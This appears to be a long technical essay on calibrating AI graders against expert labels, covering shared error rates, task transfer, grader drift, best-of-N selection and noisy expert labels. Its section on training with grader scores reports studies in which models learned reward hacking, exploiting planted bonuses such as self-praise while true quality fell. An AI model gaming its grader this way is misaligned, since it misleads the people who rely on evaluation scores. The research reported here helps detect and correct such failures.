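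The experiment simulated a team that has labels for its current model, Qwen, but none for the challenger, Gemma. Fiedler estimated the grader's sensitivity and specificity on Qwen's answers and used those estimates to correct both models' pass rates.

| Biology, graded by Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity q1 | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Specificity q0 | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| J | 0.094 | 0.382 |
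| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| Grader's pass rate | 0.699 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy after the shared correction | 0.244 | 0.577 |

Gemma was the better model by 0.048, but the raw pass rates showed it behind by 0.127. The shared correction made this wrong-signed difference 2.6 times as large, putting Gemma behind by 0.330 (95% interval −0.493 to −0.194).

The arithmetic is short. When both models share the same error rates, the term 1 − q0 cancels from the comparison, leaving the difference in pass rates divided by Qwen's J: −0.127 / 0.382 = −0.33. Dividing by J is right if the grader treats both models alike, because a one-point difference in true accuracy then moves the pass rate by only J points. But the division also magnifies any part of the difference that comes from unequal treatment. Writing A for the unlabelled model and B for the labelled one, the bias in A's corrected accuracy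 is

[θ_A (q1_A − q1_B) − (1 − θ_A)(q0_A − q0_B)] / J_B.

The numerator is the mismatch in A's pass rate. In biology it is −0.174, so the grader passes Gemma's answers about 17 percentage points less often than it would with the error rates it has on Qwen's. Dividing by the J of 0.382 gives a bias of −0.46. With a J of 0.9, the same mismatch would cause a bias of −0.19. Gemma's actual error was −0.52, and the remainder probably comes from chance differences between the audit and test questions.

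PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that an estimator of this form that borrows another model's labels is unbiased only if it uses Rogan–Gladen's weight of 1/J.

Some of the mismatch may not be grader error, because the grader assessed the reasoning while the label recorded only the final letter, and a model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning. Still, the same failure occurred with a second grader, Gemma 4 31B. J was 0.181 for Gemma 3 and 0.528 for Qwen, and the shared-correction estimate was −0.218.

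Labels for both models helped, but the estimates were still unreliable. Inversion with each model's own error rates gave a difference of −0.002, with an interval from −0.64 to +0.53. PPI++ with the same total number of labels as the shared correction gave +0.149, which has the right sign but is three times too large. Its interval, from 0.059 to 0.237, narrowly excludes the true difference. Fiedler concludes that every estimate is doubtful when J is this low. An unlucky draw may also have contributed, since all the PPI++ estimates come from the same 239 labelled questions.

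### When the difference in J looks harmless

Checking whether J differs between the models detects this problem in biology but misses it in mathematics and engineering, even with the same grader. In biology, the interval for the difference runs from −0.456 to −0.125, which excludes zero. In mathematics and engineering, the interval includes zero, but the shared correction still fails.

| Subject | Difference in J (95% interval) | True difference in accuracy | Shared correction (95% interval) |
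|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) | +0.003 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Engineering | −0.104 (−0.245 to 0.038) | +0.012 | +0.208 (0.122 to 0.319) |

The problem arises partly because J adds sensitivity and specificity together. In engineering, the grader's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. These differences partly cancel in J but add up in the bias formula. A grader can even have the same J for two models and still favour one by being more lenient toward both its good and bad answers. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better.

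A grader can measure the difference between two models correctly even when its scores for both are wrong. In law, the raw pass rates overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points, but the difference between the two rates was almost exactly right.

A grader's error rates differ between models partly because it shares mistakes with the models it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models judge other models' answers and found that a grader often accepts a wrong answer it would have given too. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The paper recommends measuring error rates separately for every pair of model and grader. Chen and colleagues also report that the same grader's error rates varied substantially between the Chatbot Arena pairs they studied, but with only 41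 to 49 labelled votes per pair, much of that variation could be chance.

### A success in Singapore

Shared error rates appeared to work well in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and the same models then graded all of it as valid or invalid. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most graders recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so a typical J was only about 0.2.

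Jain and colleagues assumed that each grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. If g_i is the share of model i's feedback that is valid, then grader j should pass a share

g_i × q1_j + (1 − g_i)(1 − q0_j).

The 14 graders and 14 models give 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns. Fitting the unknowns without expert labels gave an error of 15.8 points, because the fit reproduced the graders' leniency. With labels for five models, the error for the sixth was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule.

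The paper calls the 1.2 points a maximum error, but it is the average of six errors, one from leaving out each model in turn. The test was also easy, because five of the six models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback and only GPT-4, at 86.5%, was far from the rest. Predicting each model's rate as the median of the other five, without using the graders, would have been wrong by 1.8 points on average.

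The calibration data also included about 5,000 expert labels across five models, far more than the 100 in the audit sets considered so far. By a rough calculation, labelling 300 randomly chosen pieces of the new model's feedback would give a similar average error.

So the Singapore result is weak evidence that error rates stay the same across models, and Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Their design has two advantages over Fiedler's shared correction. Some mismatches can cancel out across the 14 graders, and with labels from several models, a team can leave one model out and measure how far off the prediction is for that model.

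### From one subject to another

When a correction is applied to a new subject, the questions change as well as the answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examined 1,176 cases in which a correction fitted on one kind of task was applied to another. The eight tasks included mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and code. Each grader output a probability that an answer was correct. Most of the labels came from fixed rules such as unit tests, and none came from experts.

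One correction, Platt scaling, converts probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and then fits a straight line. It is the closest counterpart here to an affine correction. Temperature scaling fits a slope but no intercept. The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment. The error is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, calculated from the reported changes.

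| Correction | Fitted on | Error | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| Slope and intercept | Another task, 24 labels | 0.362 | 34% |
| Slope and intercept | The same task, 16 labels | 0.278 | 12% |
| Slope only | Another task, 24 labels | 0.267 | 13% |
| Slope only | The same task, 16 labels | 0.243 | 9% |

The raw probabilities were so poor that even a badly fitting correction usually improved them. Only the last row beats the 0.25 you would get by always giving a probability of one half.

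Afrin and Shihab highlight the contrast between 34% and 9%, but these figures come from different corrections. Using labels from the right task reduced the harm from 34% to 12% with one correction and from 13% to 9% with the other. The intercept seems to be the part that transfers badly, which makes sense because it reflects how often answers were correct in the old task. Small samples also contributed, as a fifth of the two-coefficient fits had a slope close to zero.

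With four somewhat stronger graders, the transferred line made 55% of cases worse, because their raw probabilities were better to begin with. A transferred line also increased the average error of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, while 16 labels from the right task reduced it.

The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a weak warning sign of the harm. Its correlation with the harm was 0.25 in the main experiment, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled answers from the new task cannot guarantee a repair, because two tasks can look identical in their questions, answers and scores and still differ in how often the answers are correct.

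### Two sensors in Eindhoven

Van Zoest, Osei and colleagues (2019) tested the same kind of transfer between places in *Calibration of low-cost NO2 sensors in an urban air quality network*. They used a year of hourly data from Eindhoven, where two of the city's 25 nitrogen dioxide sensors stood beside reference monitors, both on busy roads. Every day, they refitted a line for each of the two sensors to the previous 30 days of data, then tried it at both sites. The figures are root-mean-square errors in micrograms per cubic metre. The "before" values differ slightly because the tests cover different hours.

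| Correction | Tested at | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line from site 1 | Site 1 | 9.91 | 9.44 |
| Line from site 2 | Site 2 | 10.67 | 8.54 |
| Line from site 2 | Site 1 | 10.00 | 11.35 |
| Line from site 1 | Site 2 | 10.64 | 11.39 |

Each line improved readings at its own site but made them worse at the other. The slope was below 1 at the first site and above 1 at the second, so each line pushed the other sensor's readings in the wrong direction. Adding ozone, weather and humidity to the regression cut the error at the second site from 10.67 to 5.80, but the correction still made readings at the first site worse. A daily constant shift transferred somewhat better, raising the error from 9.46 to 10.17 when transferred one way and lowering it from 10.68 to 9.75 the other way.

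This comparison changes both the place and the device. To separate their effects, van Zoest and colleagues put ten sensors beside one monitor for ten days and again found slopes both above and below 1, so the devices differ even in the same air. Graders do not have this problem, because two copies of the same language model with the same prompt respond alike, apart from random variation. However, a grader may react to length or style, which vary between systems, just as a sensor reacts to temperature and humidity, which vary between places.

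A correction may also stop holding when researchers calibrate a sensor beside a station and then move it, as they did with the ozone sensors in Spain and Italy.

### When the grader changes

The sensors in Eindhoven also showed signs of drift two to six months after their first calibration. The most abrupt shift came in May, when a change to the calibration factor moved the network's readings by about 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Graders are more likely to change abruptly like this, when a provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt. A falling average score can then mean that the answers got worse or that the grader became stricter.

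*Who Drifted* distinguishes a change in the grader from a decline in the product by using anchors, a fixed set of human-labeled answers that the current grader rescores at regular intervals. A decline in the product cannot affect the anchors, because they are old answers. If the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes on the anchors, the grader has changed.

Someone who checks this gap after every new score will eventually see an alarming result by chance. Li found that a standard test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. Li's own test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 for each rubric and each direction of change. After each rescored anchor, it multiplies the stake by a factor that averages 1 if the grader is unchanged and tends to exceed 1 if the grader has moved in that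 direction. The test raises an alarm when a stake reaches 100. If the grader is unchanged, Ville's inequality limits the chance of this ever happening to at most 1% per stake, however often anyone checks. With five rubrics and two directions, there are ten stakes, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

A second monitor tracks the scores of new answers within each stratum. If the anchors trigger an alarm before this monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterwards, the method attributes the change to the grader. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system.

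Li tested the method by replacing one Gemini model with another that gave scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher on most rubrics, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new answers, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs. The median delay was 498 answers, or about 100 rescored anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected 7% of the replacements. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, it detected 83% with 200 anchors.

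A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the scores of new answers. When the method waited for up to 300 extra answers for the anchor scores to trigger an alarm, it correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. Using too few anchors can be worse than using none. In another test, which artificially lowered scores by 0.25, the smaller anchor set usually triggered the alarm too late, and the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

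Anchors are a safeguard that needs no new expert labels, but they only show how the grader scores old answers. If a new system writes in a style that the grader overrates, its scores will be too high and the anchors' scores won't change.

### Answers chosen for their scores

Developers also use graders to choose answers, often by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring answer tends to be good, but it also tends to be overrated by the grader.

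Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of this effect for normally distributed scores. If V is the variance of the grader's errors, λ the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, and m_N the expected maximum of N standard normal values, the best of N answers is overrated on average by

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N.

Suppose true quality and the grader's noise both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the grader has no bias. Then λ is 0.5, and m_N for ten answers is 1.54. The highest-scoring answer scores 3.3 points above the average answer but is only 1.6 points better. A plain shift fitted to ordinary answers would be zero, so it would leave the whole exaggeration in place. Inversion wouldn't remove it either, because the slope of scores on quality is 1.

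A regression line does better here, because its slope of 0.5 turns 3.3 back into 1.6. Choosing an answer by its score alone does not change the average quality of answers with that score, so a regression correction can still work after this kind of selection if the line remains accurate at the top of the scale.

A correction also has to describe the comparison it will be used for. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The correlation between scores and reference labels was 0.47 across all answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. On some prompts, almost every model gives a good answer and gets a high score, which raises the overall correlation without helping anyone choose between those answers.

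With normally distributed scores, selection captures a share of the possible improvement equal to the correlation. The overall correlation implies a share of 47% and the within-prompt correlation implies 27%, but the grader captured 21%. Ties probably explain much of the gap between 27% and 21%, since two thirds of the pairs had equal scores. When a grader picks answers within prompts, the correction should use differences within prompts too.

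### Systems trained on the grader's scores

Training is more damaging because it changes the answers themselves. Suppose a grader adds half a point, on a scale from 0 to 1, to any answer that contains self-praise, and that 2% of answers contain it before training. An audit set of 100 contains about two such answers, and the average bias is 0.01. If training rewards high scores until nearly every answer contains self-praise, the average bias approaches 0.5, but the old correction still subtracts only 0.01.

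Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from a larger model plus a 0.5 bonus for a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The total score typically kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

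Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Exploitation began anywhere between training steps 68 and 478, and Wang and colleagues found that it began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. A correction that passes a check early in training may therefore fail a few hundred steps later.

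Graders with no planted bias fail in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to decide which criteria in a scoring guide each answer met. They counted a credit as wrong only if three stronger models all rejected it. Among criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the last check, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

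The GPT-4o-mini grader's score kept rising while the reference score levelled off. On HealthBench, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The reference is a panel of AI models, so expert labels could give different shares of wrong credits, but the difference between the two graders is large.

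Labels for excellent answers can help a correction hold for longer. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained with an initial scoring guide peaked early and then declined, but refining the guide with varied, very good answers kept performance high for longer. An automatic optimiser can also find a grader's blind spots without anyone looking for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that found a grader's bias towards certain keywords, although nothing in its earlier steps had suggested it.

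Any correction based on the grader's old errors is unreliable for such a system. A random audit of the system's current answers still gives an unbiased estimate of their average quality, but by then the grader's scores may be so weakly related to quality that using them barely reduces the number of expert labels needed.

### Checking and refitting

The most direct check is to have experts label a few random new answers in each stratum, then subtract the score given by the old correction from each expert label. If the average of these residuals is clearly different from zero, the old correction has failed in that stratum. Landesberg and Narayan ran this test on five systems that answered Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the reference labels. The correction fitted on the base system passed for a near copy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a system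 designed to be unhelpful, whose answers were 0.31 points worse than the correction predicted. After a failure, they would either refit the correction or make no claim about the level of quality.

Passing such a test means little if there are few labels. In the three-stratum example, with 20 fresh labels in each stratum, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an error of about 0.6 points for factual answers, 1.1 for long-form answers and 0.75 for code, and it will often miss smaller errors.

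It therefore seems better to always add the average residual to the old intercept, even when that average is not statistically significant. This keeps the old slope and makes the estimated average unbiased for the new answers. In the example, 60 fresh labels give a standard error of 0.17, compared with 0.13 from the original 100.

The analyst should also plot the residuals against the score, because the average residual can be zero even when the correction is useless. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which a grader gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%. These probabilities are right in the old task but reversed in the new one. The average residual is zero in both tasks, but in the new task the residuals fall steeply as the score rises. A clear trend means the slope needs refitting. Plots against answer length and against the system that wrote the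 answer can reveal other failures.

To share error rates between models, a team should label answers from each and report intervals for the differences in J, sensitivity and specificity. With 100 labels per model (60 for good answers), a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the interval for the difference in J extends 0.23 either way. A specificity gap of 0.2 could easily go undetected, yet it would bias the corrected pass rate by 13 points, so Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing. Once each model has its own labels, PPI++ can use them directly, which leaves little reason to share error rates.

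A rule for refitting can start from what has changed.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The grader's model, prompt or scale | Score the audited answers again and refit every line. The old expert labels remain usable. |
| The system under evaluation | Label random answers from the new system in each stratum and update the intercepts. |
| The subject or type of task | Make it a new stratum with its own labels. |
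| Training or selection on the grader's scores | Label answers from every version whose quality the team will report, and use none of the old labels for them. |
| Nothing known | Rescore anchors continuously and label a few new answers at fixed intervals. |

In every case, a clear trend in the residuals means the slope needs refitting too. Teams that repeat these checks every week need a test like Li's, or a stricter threshold, to keep false alarms from accumulating. If no expert can label answers from a new system, a report can still include the grader's score for that system, but not as an estimate of what experts would say.

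## What if the experts are noisy or biased themselves?

Auder and colleagues assume that reference stations are right on average, but the errors in expert labels are more complicated. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) groups these errors by whether they come from the item (e.g. an ambiguous claim that misleads everyone), the person (e.g. a lasting lack of expertise) or the occasion (e.g. tiredness).

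An expert's one-off mistakes average out over many labels. One expert's harshness averages out only if many experts do the labeling, and an error that all experts make never averages out.

### Random errors

Suppose an expert label is Y = T + e, where T is the mark the answer deserves and e is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to T and to the grader's score. The reliability R of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from T:

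R = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)).

Such errors do not bias the regression correction. Since e does not vary with Z, Cov(Y, Z) is the same as with perfect experts, and so is the slope. But the labels scatter more widely around the line, which makes the estimate less precise. If the grader's scores correlate at 0.8 with the true marks, an expert reliability of 0.8 lowers the share of labels saved from 64% to 51%. The team then needs about 69% more labels than it would with perfect experts.

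Inversion is more vulnerable because it needs the slope of the scores on true quality, β. Regressing the scores on noisy labels gives a flatter slope:

Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = Rβ.

With a true slope of 0.6 and a reliability R of 0.8, the fitted slope is 0.48. If a new system's average score is 0.12 higher than the old one's, the real improvement is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.20, but inverting the fitted slope gives 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. An analyst who knows R can correct this by dividing the fitted slope by R.

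Even random expert mistakes can bias the corrected estimate when labels are pass/fail, because a mistake on a good answer always lowers its score and a mistake on a bad answer always raises it. If 90% of answers are good and experts misjudge 10% of each kind, they pass 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A correction fitted to their labels then also estimates 82% instead of 90%.

The experts' errors also distort the grader's measured error rates. The grader in the example has a true sensitivity of 0.9 and a true specificity of 0.7. Half of the answers that the experts fail are actually good, so if the grader's errors are independent of the experts', its measured specificity is only 0.40. Its measured sensitivity is 0.89, so J is 0.29 instead of 0.6. If the team reuses these rates for a system whose true pass rate is 60%, the grader passes 66% of its answers and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an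 estimate of about 20%. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels in the calibration set as true, so their confidence intervals don't account for expert errors.

### Errors that experts share

If experts are half a point too generous on average, the corrected average will be half a point too high. The estimate is the experts' average plus an adjustment that averages zero, so the experts' bias remains.

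Stratified audits can also bias comparisons between strata, because a team will naturally send code to programmers and legal answers to lawyers. If the programmers mark half a point more harshly than the lawyers, code will look half a point worse relative to legal answers than it is. The team can check for this by having both groups label some of the same answers, where both are competent. When comparing systems, it should give every expert a random mix of the systems' answers without naming the systems. The experts in *GDPval* compared work without being told who or what had produced it. This prevents them from favouring a source by name, but they may still share a taste for a certain style.

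An error that the experts share with the grader is harder to find. Suppose both give long answers one undeserved point. The difference between their scores, Z − Y, is then zero, and the audit shows nothing to correct. If the grader gives 1.5 undeserved points and the experts give 1, the correction removes only the extra half point. In both cases, a system can still gain a point after correction by writing longer answers.

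A shared error can even make the grader look better, because it tends to raise the correlation between scores and labels. Medical researchers call the gap between a test's apparent and true accuracy "gold standard bias", according to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022). The paper cites a 1990 study concluding that apparent sensitivity and specificity are too high when the errors of the test and the reference are highly correlated. Both were too low in the pass/fail example above, where the errors were independent.

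Human annotators and model graders may share a bias toward longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared the two in several languages. The annotators often preferred the longer response, most of all in Hindi, where they did so in 85.6% of comparisons on relevance. GPT-4o-mini's preference for length was 11.3 points stronger than the annotators', while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. An audit against these annotators would reveal only these differences, not the shared preference. Some of the longer responses may have been better, however.

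*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated ratings of requests written by language learners to show how to test whether a grader rewards length more than human raters do. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model scores. Regressing the difference between the two scores on length revealed this extra effect, which the earlier checks of consistency and agreement had missed. But the test can't show whether the human raters' own preference for length was justified.

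Air-quality networks can also have a bias that all their low-cost sensors share. *Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (2022) describes a hypothetical part of a city where burning tyres produce pollution that every such sensor underestimates, so that only a reference instrument could reveal the error. In grading, there is often no better reference than an expert, but a team could test experts for a particular bias directly. For example, it could write a plain and a padded version of the same answer and assign them to experts at random.

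### How well experts agree

HealthBench, a medical benchmark, includes an unusually large set of expert judgements. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which were judged by exactly two physicians.

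The benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Macro F1 measures agreement, giving equal weight to "met" and "not met", and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709, and the physicians' ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested another grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the same cases and found 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

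The physicians judged 77% of criteria met, and two people giving verdicts at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time, so by a rough calculation the correlation between two physicians' verdicts on the same case is only about 0.37. As with TASTE, this disagreement limits how many labels a grader can save. Even a grader that predicted exactly what share of physicians would pass each response could save only about 37% of the labels, because the rest of the variance depends on which physician judges the case.

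Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to differences in physicians' general leniency and 15.8% to the criterion. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. That seems too high, because their model has no term for the response, so the remainder also includes differences in quality that physicians agree on. The disagreement rate implies that noise makes up roughly 60% of the variance. No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't separate firm differences of opinion from lapses.

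Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. In a subset with extra annotations, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Clearer questions might therefore make labels more reliable, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

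*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts part of HealthBench for Japan. Two physicians independently judged responses against its criteria and agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared judgements, slightly less often than the HealthBench physicians did. But their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was higher, at 0.51, whereas the HealthBench figures imply about 0.37. The raw agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to reliability. The researchers settled the disagreements in a further review before using the labels to check their automated grader.

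Agreement also depends on what experts have to judge. On the pass/fail criteria of *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where graders could award partial credit, only 46.7% of pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other, compared with 40% of pairs of one human and one automated score. On average, the automated grader scored work 6.4 points higher than the humans did.

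### One label on each of many items

When labels are noisy, it is tempting to have several experts label each item. For estimating an average, it is usually better to label more items. If a team spends B labels by giving m labels to each of B/m random items, and the experts' errors are independent, the variance of the average label is

[ m Var(T) + Var(e) ] / B,

which is smallest when m is 1. A second label on the same item averages out only expert error, while a label on a new item also averages out differences between items. With a reliability of 0.8, two labels on each of 50 items give a variance 80% larger than one label on each of 100. If the team also uses a grader whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the true marks, the variance is still 59% larger.

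Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for choosing the better of two pass/fail classifiers. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of choosing correctly, unless the label errors systematically favour the worse classifier or unlabelled items are expensive. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

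They make an exception when the exact accuracy matters more than the ranking. In the earlier example, where experts misjudged 10% of answers and passed 82% instead of 90%, labelling more items would not remove the bias. A majority vote of three independent experts would misjudge only 2.8% and pass about 88%. This works only if the experts tend to misjudge different answers.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, recommend more raters per item. In their simulations with chatbot safety ratings, several measures worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per item. Some of these measures compare the whole spread of opinion on an item, which one rating cannot show, so their recommendation doesn't contradict the formula for an average.

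Their results do show why it matters who gives the labels. In one comparison based on 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation did not account for which ratings came from the same person and 0.045 when it did. One person's labels all reflect that person's habits, so they contain less information than the same number of labels from different people. In HealthBench, the 2.4% of variance due to leniency corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. An audit by a single physician would typically be off by that much however many items they labelled, while dividing the items at random among ten physicians would reduce the error to about 2 points.

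### Why some repeats are still needed

With only one label per item, a team can't distinguish expert error from real differences between answers. It can measure the labels' reliability, R, by having two experts independently label a random part of the audit set. The correlation between their labels estimates R if their errors are independent and equally variable. If the experts make the same mistakes, the estimate will be too high.

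The estimate is also imprecise when the audit is small. With 30 doubly labelled items and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90, so inversion could exaggerate a change by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. This is another reason to prefer regression when the audit set comes from the right population.

Collecting several labels per item can also correct for experts' mistakes. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) notes that human coders make random errors even when the rules are clear, and proposes a method that uses several imperfect labels per item. For pass/fail labels, two per item are enough to estimate the experts' error rate if they misjudge good and bad answers equally often. If the two rates differ, estimating them requires at least three independent labels per item, or a more reliable judgement of some items.

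In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) correct noisy human labels with a smaller set of more reliable judgements. They simulated 50,000 items with machine scores, about 5,000 of which also had labels from two coders. An adjudicator, whose verdict counted as the truth, judged 10 to 25% of those 5,000 items. The method applies the correction twice, first using the adjudicated items to correct the coders' labels, and then using the corrected labels to correct the machine scores.

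Treating the coders' majority label as the truth gave averages with little bias, because errors in the two directions nearly cancelled. But the 95% intervals contained the true average only 82%, 57% and 43% of the time in the three scenarios, probably because the standard formula does not account for habits that affect all of a coder's labels. Estimates of how the outcome varied with a characteristic of the items were much worse. The true coefficient was 1, and the methods without adjudication, including the majority label, underestimated it by 0.41 to 0.85. Hard items misled both coders at once, so voting did not remove the error.

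With the double correction, the intervals for the average contained the true value 94 to 95% of the time. The estimate's typical error was 19%, 12% and 1% smaller than with the adjudicated labels alone, and the gain was smallest where the coders were least reliable. These audits were far larger than 100 items, so a small team can expect less precise results.

Adjudicators can concentrate on the items where coders disagree, as long as every item has a known chance of selection. They must also judge some items where the coders agree, or nobody will find the mistakes that both coders made. If the adjudicators also overrate long answers, the final estimate will still contain that bias.
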